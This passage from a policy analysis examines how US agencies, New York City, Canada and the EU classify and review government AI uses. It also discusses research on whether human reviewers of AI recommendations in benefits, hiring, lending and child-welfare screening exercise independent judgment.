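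The Department of Agriculture's 2024 inventory listed 82 operational uses of AI. For *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), the department's inspector general picked eight whose descriptions suggested that the output was a principal basis for a significant decision, then asked for the documents behind each classification. The classifications should have come from reviews, but the department's technology office had not performed or documented these as required.

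This does not prove that USDA misclassified any of the eight. The inspectors chose the uses most likely to be high-impact, so the result cannot be generalized to the other 74. But review mattered most for these uses, and without it an inventory label is little more than the opinion of the person who filled in the form.

USDA agreed to require an impact assessment form for every AI use. It also promised a checklist for technology purchases, and the Chief AI Officer (CAIO) or a delegate would approve or reject each submission. Requiring approval is stricter than Vought's memo, which requires only notice to the CAIO. Checking purchases would still miss uses that staff invent later, as VA's clinicians did.

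GAO found a different problem at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, whose inventory of AI uses was incomplete and contained flawed entries. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested the agency's internal inventory of June 2025 for missing and inconsistent information and found at least one problem in the entries for 62 of the 126 active uses. The inventory also omitted several tools that help investigators gather online information for criminal cases, as well as the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometrics. IRS officials had not known that the contractor was using AI.

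Officials in the IRS's criminal investigation unit said OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools and that an entry might have revealed sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. The first explanation is plausible, and the unit planned to submit seven more uses after OMB clarified the instructions. The second is weaker because the IRS could have kept the details in a separate list and put only a general description in the main one.

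Classification can fail even when a use is listed, as it did with one IRS entry. The agency had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose which taxpayers to audit for suspected non-compliance. The IRS put all three uses in one entry, and officials defended this by saying the uses had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries so that the agency could consider whether each use was high-impact. GAO is right, because an audit done to gather research data and one done because of a suspected underpayment may have different consequences for the taxpayer, and a single label can hide the more serious use.

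These problems predate the high-impact category. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the 2022 inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five agencies had given complete information for every use. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO checked whether the data were complete and accurate, so its figures do not measure how often agencies understated a system's risk.

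Homeland Security had similar difficulties. GAO recommended that the department verify the accuracy of its inventory entries. According to Biometric Update, the department's inspector general later found that the department had no formal process for identifying, reviewing and validating the data it reported. These findings make the department's unexplained label changes in 2026 less surprising.

In both cases where American inspectors examined how an agency had treated a particular tool, they thought the agency had been too lenient. But they had reasons to look at those tools, so the audits don't show that agencies usually misclassify their systems. Estimating an error rate would require reclassifying a random sample of uses labelled not high-impact, which none of the audits did.

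### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a comparison from private employment, where employers themselves decide whether the law's duties apply to them. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" their discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a conclusion reached another way.

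For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have used such tools, may have decided that a tool's score had too little influence on hiring decisions for the law to apply, or may have broken the law. Outsiders could not tell which explanation applied, and the title refers to this ambiguity.

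The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Job applicants rarely know what software an employer uses, so a small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

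The study's low count cannot be used as an estimate for government. Private employers do not have to list the tools they consider exempt, while US agencies generally must list uses they classify as not high-impact. The city's law also requires bias audits rather than human oversight. Its test is narrower than the federal one, since a decision can have several principal bases but only one factor can count for more than all the others.

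A test based on how much weight a score carries is hard to apply here too, because that information is held inside the organisation. The Comptroller's comparison of the two sets of checks is also relevant. A regulator had missed potential violations, which suggests that the quality of an outside review matters as much as whether one takes place.

### Who can correct a wrong classification

| | United States | Canada | European Union |
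|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the classification | The agency | The department, through its questionnaire | The provider |
| Who can correct it or press for a correction | The agency's CAIO can reverse a determination; OMB and auditors can press for a change | The Treasury Board Secretariat and, from level II, a peer reviewer can press for a new assessment | A market surveillance authority can order a correction |
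| Consequence | The safeguards apply, and the agency must stop a use that lacks them unless it has a waiver | The duties of the higher level apply; sanctions are possible | The provider must comply by a deadline and may face a fine or withdrawal of the system |

An American chief AI officer works for the agency that made the determination, and Vought's memo does not expressly let OMB overturn it. OMB still has informal influence because it also oversees agencies' budgets. Inspectors general and GAO can publish their disagreement and follow up on recommendations, but the agency decides what to do. SBA and VA agreed to act without conceding that their classifications were wrong.

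Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat has more authority over departments than an inspector general has over an agency, because it can impose sanctions. But even when someone finds an error in a score, the department itself redoes the assessment.

The EU gives an outside body the strongest power. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on the market, must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider wrongly relied on the Article 6(3) exception. If the authority concludes the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to bring the system into compliance and can set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline can be fined, and the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn. A provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules faces a fine even if it then complies. The Act's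 fines for breaching providers' main duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Suppose a supplier registers a tool for housing applications as preparatory work, and a tenants' group shows the regulator that the tool recommends refusals. In the EU, the regulator can demand the supplier's written assessment and order the supplier to meet the high-risk requirements for every copy sold there. In the United States, a tenants' group could complain to the agency, its inspector general or a journalist, but Vought's memo gives the group no right to a decision.

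Article 80 refers to systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3), so it is less clear that it covers systems whose provider wrongly believes they have no listed use. In that case, the regulator would probably have to rely on its general powers. Fines may also be unavailable when a public authority builds its own system, because each member state decides how far it will fine public bodies. It is too early to know how often regulators will use their Article 80 power, because the duties for Annex III systems have not yet begun.

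### Should someone outside the agency review downgrades?

The audits strengthen the case for having someone outside the agency review a decision to move a use below the threshold. Such a decision is hard to challenge afterwards because "the file gets thinner" when the department lowers its view of a system's risk, as Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop about Homeland Security's July revision.

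Ordinary audits come too late to replace such a review. GAO's work on the IRS ran from April 2024 to March 2026, and the rules changed during that time. An early outside review could also settle a disagreement like the one at SBA before a model flags many borrowers.

The main objection to requiring another approval is that it would delay useful tools. A VA leader told the inspectors that government policy was to avoid needless bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That fairly describes the aim of Vought's memo. Delay also harms the public, for instance if clinicians spend evenings typing notes that a tool could have drafted.

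Agencies are also short of experts. The IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 because it had lost staff, and its research and analytics unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI. Langevin notes that some CAIOs are acting officials or have unrelated duties as well. A central reviewer would need people who understand both the model and the programme, and might have to recruit them from agencies that already have too few.

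Reviewing the recorded downgrades would take little work, however. If each review took two working days, the 110 downgrades in the 2025 inventories would take 220 days, or about one full-time post for the whole government. Reviewers could also examine a downgrade after the tool was in use and have the power to reverse it, so most projects would not have to wait.

More seriously, such a review would have missed the main failures the auditors found. VA recorded no rebuttals, so its chat tools would never have reached the reviewer, and SBA's fraud model was not in the inventory. If outsiders reviewed only recorded rebuttals, agencies would also have a new reason not to record them.

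The IRS's new procedure has the same gap. Under its February 2026 policy, high-impact uses go to a panel of tax specialists, data scientists and lawyers, but the panel would not see a use that the business unit had wrongly labelled as lower-risk. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, has a better starting point. Its AI safety team reviews potential high-impact uses, according to Langevin.

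A reviewer would therefore also need to sample uses that agencies have simply labelled not high-impact. The 2025 inventories list roughly 3,000 of these, so a random 5% sample would contain about 150. At the same two days per case, reviewing the sample and the 110 rebuttals would occupy two or three people. The sample would also provide an error rate, which the existing audits cannot. Finding unlisted systems would require other methods, such as searching contracts for AI. An IRS official who had tested this method considered it feasible.

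## Whether human reviewers exercise independent judgment

An outside reviewer who sampled these uses would still have to check whether officials reach their own conclusions. The American exemption for AI that is not a principal basis for a decision usually rests on the assumption that they do, as does the EU's exemption for summaries of medical reports. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments and the records of working agencies. People in these studies rarely followed AI blindly, but they often missed its mistakes, and they did better when they had other information about the case.

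### What an override rate can show

The most obvious measure of independent judgment is the override rate, the share of cases in which an official departs from the AI's output. A low rate does not by itself show rubber-stamping, because officials should usually agree with a tool that is usually right.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations on benefit claims and 20 of them are wrong. In one office, officials find and reverse all 20. In another, they reverse 20 recommendations at random and will probably miss every wrong one. Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but the random reversals add about 20 new errors to the 20 that the tool made.

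Some regulators nevertheless treat frequent agreement between reviewers and an algorithm as a warning sign. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites European and British data protection guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. Applied strictly, that test would penalise the use of an accurate tool, because reviewers would seldom have reason to disagree with it.

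The override rate is more useful when calculated separately for right and wrong outputs. Officials who reverse 70% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones must be drawing on something besides the AI. If they reverse 5% of each, they cannot tell the two apart. An agency can make this comparison only if it knows which outputs were wrong, and ordinary case records rarely show that. Researchers can make it in an experiment, where they choose which outputs are wrong.

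### Caseworkers and planted errors

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, did this with 125 caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the federal programme that helps low-income households buy food. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers had prepared a correct and an incorrect suggestion for every question, so they could set the accuracy of the advice each person saw.

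| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the chatbot's least accurate suggestions helped caseworkers on average. But on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so a group that would have answered 75 out of 100 correctly would get only about 25 right. Many of these caseworkers would have answered correctly without the chatbot's suggestion.

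Caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they answered only 65% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 22% without help. Their disagreements with the AI on the other 35% were all mistakes, so an agency could wrongly take a similar disagreement rate as proof of independent judgment.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often a careful official would accept a wrong answer. The caseworkers cover many programmes and do not decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, whereas an official who follows the federal hiring memo has the whole application to read. More than a third of the caseworkers also failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those caseworkers in the main results because they thought distraction was part of the job. The results therefore apply best to an official who glances at a recommendation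 between other tasks, and an agency cannot know how many of its officials work that way unless it checks.

### Influence without obedience

AI can also change people's decisions even when they often reject its advice, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, which reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants, either to hire one for an arithmetic task or to lend one money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed or how much that applicant repaid.

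About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the participants showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow a machine's advice) rather than automation bias (a tendency to defer to it).

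The AI still changed whom the professionals chose. They favoured women over men when working alone. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory generic one.

This result is a problem for the American test. The professionals knew about the bias, saw each applicant's details and often rejected the AI's advice, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that they were deciding for themselves. Nobody could have shown that the AI's grade was the reason for rejecting any particular woman. The researchers could see the effect only by comparing many decisions made with and without the AI. An agency that looks only at the reasons in individual files could miss the same effect.

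The participants worked in the private sector and were playing for a few euros, so officials who have to answer for real decisions might behave differently. The professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own, and Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more when it supported their existing beliefs. An official who already distrusts certain claimants might accept a high fraud score without question and look for faults in a low one. The official would be using their own judgment, but the score would make their prejudice look objective.

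In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out well, which makes it hard for a reviewer to improve.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

The best evidence in favor of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used government records on the family to give staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The tool labels an investigation mandatory for the reports with the highest predicted risk that a child will have to leave home, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close one of these reports without investigating.

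After launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

The tool clearly influenced the staff, who investigated 71% of the reports that belonged in the mandatory group, up from 58% before launch, although the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they also noticed many scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, as more than half of the investigations into the underestimated cases led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% for the others.

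Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Without investigating, they closed 34% of all reports labelled mandatory and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They could therefore recognise mistaken labels to some extent, but they still investigated most of the families the fault had put in the top group. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons the score did not capture.

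The staff had several advantages over a typical reviewer of AI output. They knew what the caller had said, information the model didn't have, and could look up the records behind the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, so staff had few large errors to catch. The Allegheny results support the hiring memo's condition that officials read the whole application, but they do not show that officials would catch errors without doing so.

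Staff turnover could also weaken this protection. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people who joined after the tool's launch would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, gives some reason to doubt that they would. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Closer agreement is not always worse, but if an agency decides a tool is not high-impact because its experienced staff rely on it very little, it might need to reconsider after those staff retire.

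*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with it, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and lacked context. This is close to the independent reasoning that an exemption assumes.

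However, the caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. Agencies often act on these extreme scores. For example, a fraud model may send investigators only the 2% of claims with the highest scores. The transcripts also show how caseworkers justified their decisions, but the caseworkers might have decided differently without a score.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

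Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green put Canada's directive in the group that emphasises discretion. He argued that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the research contradicts this assumption.

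Police in London believed that matches from a live face recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges disagree with risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training and explanations are the usual remedies, but training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

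Green's second argument is that a human reviewer makes a flawed tool look safe and takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a face recognition error, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and disciplined the detective. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible than the detective, because they had decided to use it.

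Green also criticised a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objected that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that never changes any has no purpose.

The same objection applies to the federal hiring memo, under which officials are expected to reach the result they would have reached from the source documents. The objection is strong for a tool that scores or recommends, but weaker for one that finds the relevant page in an 80-page application, because that tool can save time without changing who gets the job.

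Green's evidence has limits too. The Allegheny study is a counterexample, which he acknowledged in passing. Much of the other research measures whether people make better decisions than an algorithm, while the American threshold depends on whether the decision rests on the algorithm. A judge who detains someone against the tool's advice may be making a bad decision, but that decision does not rest on the tool. The evidence therefore weakens the case for human review as a safeguard more than it weakens the claim that officials decide for themselves.

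Agencies should not take much comfort from that, because a bad independent decision can do as much harm as a bad automated one.

A more practical objection to Green is that agencies also make many mistakes without AI. By one estimate, 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. If an agency had to prove that its reviewers could catch every type of AI error, it might keep an older process that was worse. Green would let agencies use algorithms, but they would first have to justify each high-stakes tool in writing, with evidence that human oversight works and that the tool improves human decisions, and then get public approval.

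Public approval of every tool would be slow, and few members of the public would have the time or knowledge to assess one. The evidence requirement is easier to defend, particularly for a tool that an agency exempts because of its human reviewers. The agency would have to support the factual claim on which the exemption depends.

### Staff cuts and time per case

Even capable reviewers need time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on decision aids, and that people rely on them less when they have to answer for the outcome.

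In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, the US Department of Agriculture's IT programme manager and security lead, told a conference in Washington that his department could no longer keep a human in the loop. "We just don't have the resources anymore", he said, and AI tools would have to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

Rojas's remark shows that an agency can lose the people it needs for oversight while its use of AI is growing, and similar cuts in a benefits office would leave officials less time for each claim. But he was discussing IT and network security, not decisions about food aid or farm loans, so his remark does not show that benefits officials have stopped reading files. He also wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and to run unattended only where the agency had analysed its networks and managed the risks well.

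Suppose ten officials review 40,000 claims a year, and each spends 1,600 hours on the work. They have 24 minutes for each claim. If four leave and the number of claims stays the same, the remaining six have a little over 14 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, they can no longer do that for every claim.

### How an agency could measure independent review

An auditor could make this calculation from staffing records alone. If the case system logs how long each file is open, the auditor can also look for individual decisions that were made too quickly. Someone who approves a 30-page application in 40 seconds has not read it. However, an official who spends 20 minutes on the application may still accept whatever the AI recommends, so a longer review does not prove that the official exercised independent judgment.

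In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) collected more detailed records in a randomised trial with staff who decide unemployment insurance claims in Colorado. Their AI system suggested topics to investigate and drafted questions for the claimant and the employer about why a job had ended. The researchers recorded the number of questions, how many seconds each decision took and what changes staff made to the AI's drafts. The state's quality assurance team judged the results.

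In the trial, staff who used the AI system worked no faster and produced no better questions than staff who worked without it. They liked the system, and their questions were much better than those in the historical files, which many agencies would have considered enough reason to adopt it. But the staff without the AI must also have done better than the historical files, perhaps because they knew they were being assessed. Any test of reviewers has to allow for this, since officials may read more carefully than usual during an audit.

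A supervisor could reduce the problem by putting files with known AI errors into the normal queue and counting how many the officials correct. The files should come from closed cases so that a missed error harms nobody. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that deliberately giving staff wrong scores for live child-welfare reports would be unethical. The test also needs files with correct AI output, because otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Fifty planted errors would give a rough estimate of how often officials catch them. If they caught 40, their true detection rate would probably be between 69% and 91%.

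Blind review is better than planted errors for detecting the kind of influence that Gaudeul and colleagues found, since a slightly biased grade may not contain an obvious mistake. A second official decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's output, and the agency compares how often each official's decisions match the AI's recommendations. Counting disagreements between the two officials is not enough, because people disagree about difficult cases even without AI.

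Suppose officials who see the AI's recommendation agree with it in 95% of cases, and officials who do not see it reach the same result in 80%. The AI has then probably changed the outcome of about 15 cases in every 100. A third official could check whether those changes were improvements, and some may be. But even if they were, the agency would find it hard to argue that its decisions did not depend on the AI. It would still need a rule for how much influence is too much, and the American memo does not contain one.

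A blind review would take a modest amount of staff time for a large programme. Reviewing 200 files at 30 minutes each takes 100 hours. In unemployment insurance, federal and state quality assurance teams already check a random sample of decisions every quarter, so they might be able to add a blind review to that work.

An agency could also ask officials to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's output. Green cites evidence that this can improve decisions made with an algorithm's help, and the agency could also see how often officials change their minds. But officials would first have to study the file without help, which would lose much of the time a summary saves. This approach would suit fraud scores or hiring recommendations better than summaries.

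### Whether the policies require such evidence

None of the three policies requires an agency or provider to measure whether reviewers exercise independent judgment before an exemption applies. The American memo requires only written documentation, and the accuracy checks in the hiring memo test the AI, not the officials. The Colorado researchers tested their system on past claims, so an agency could gather some evidence the same way before launch and repeat the test afterwards.

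An EU provider could test its system with a group of case handlers before classifying it, but the rules on the exception do not require this. The AI Act's duty to help overseers recognise when they are relying too much on a system does not cover exempt systems.

In Canada, human involvement does not exempt a system, so the problem arises only at impact levels III and IV, where a human must make the final decision. An official who approved all recommendations without reading them could appear to meet this requirement. The 2024 proposal to record overrides would give departments some of the data they need to identify such officials.
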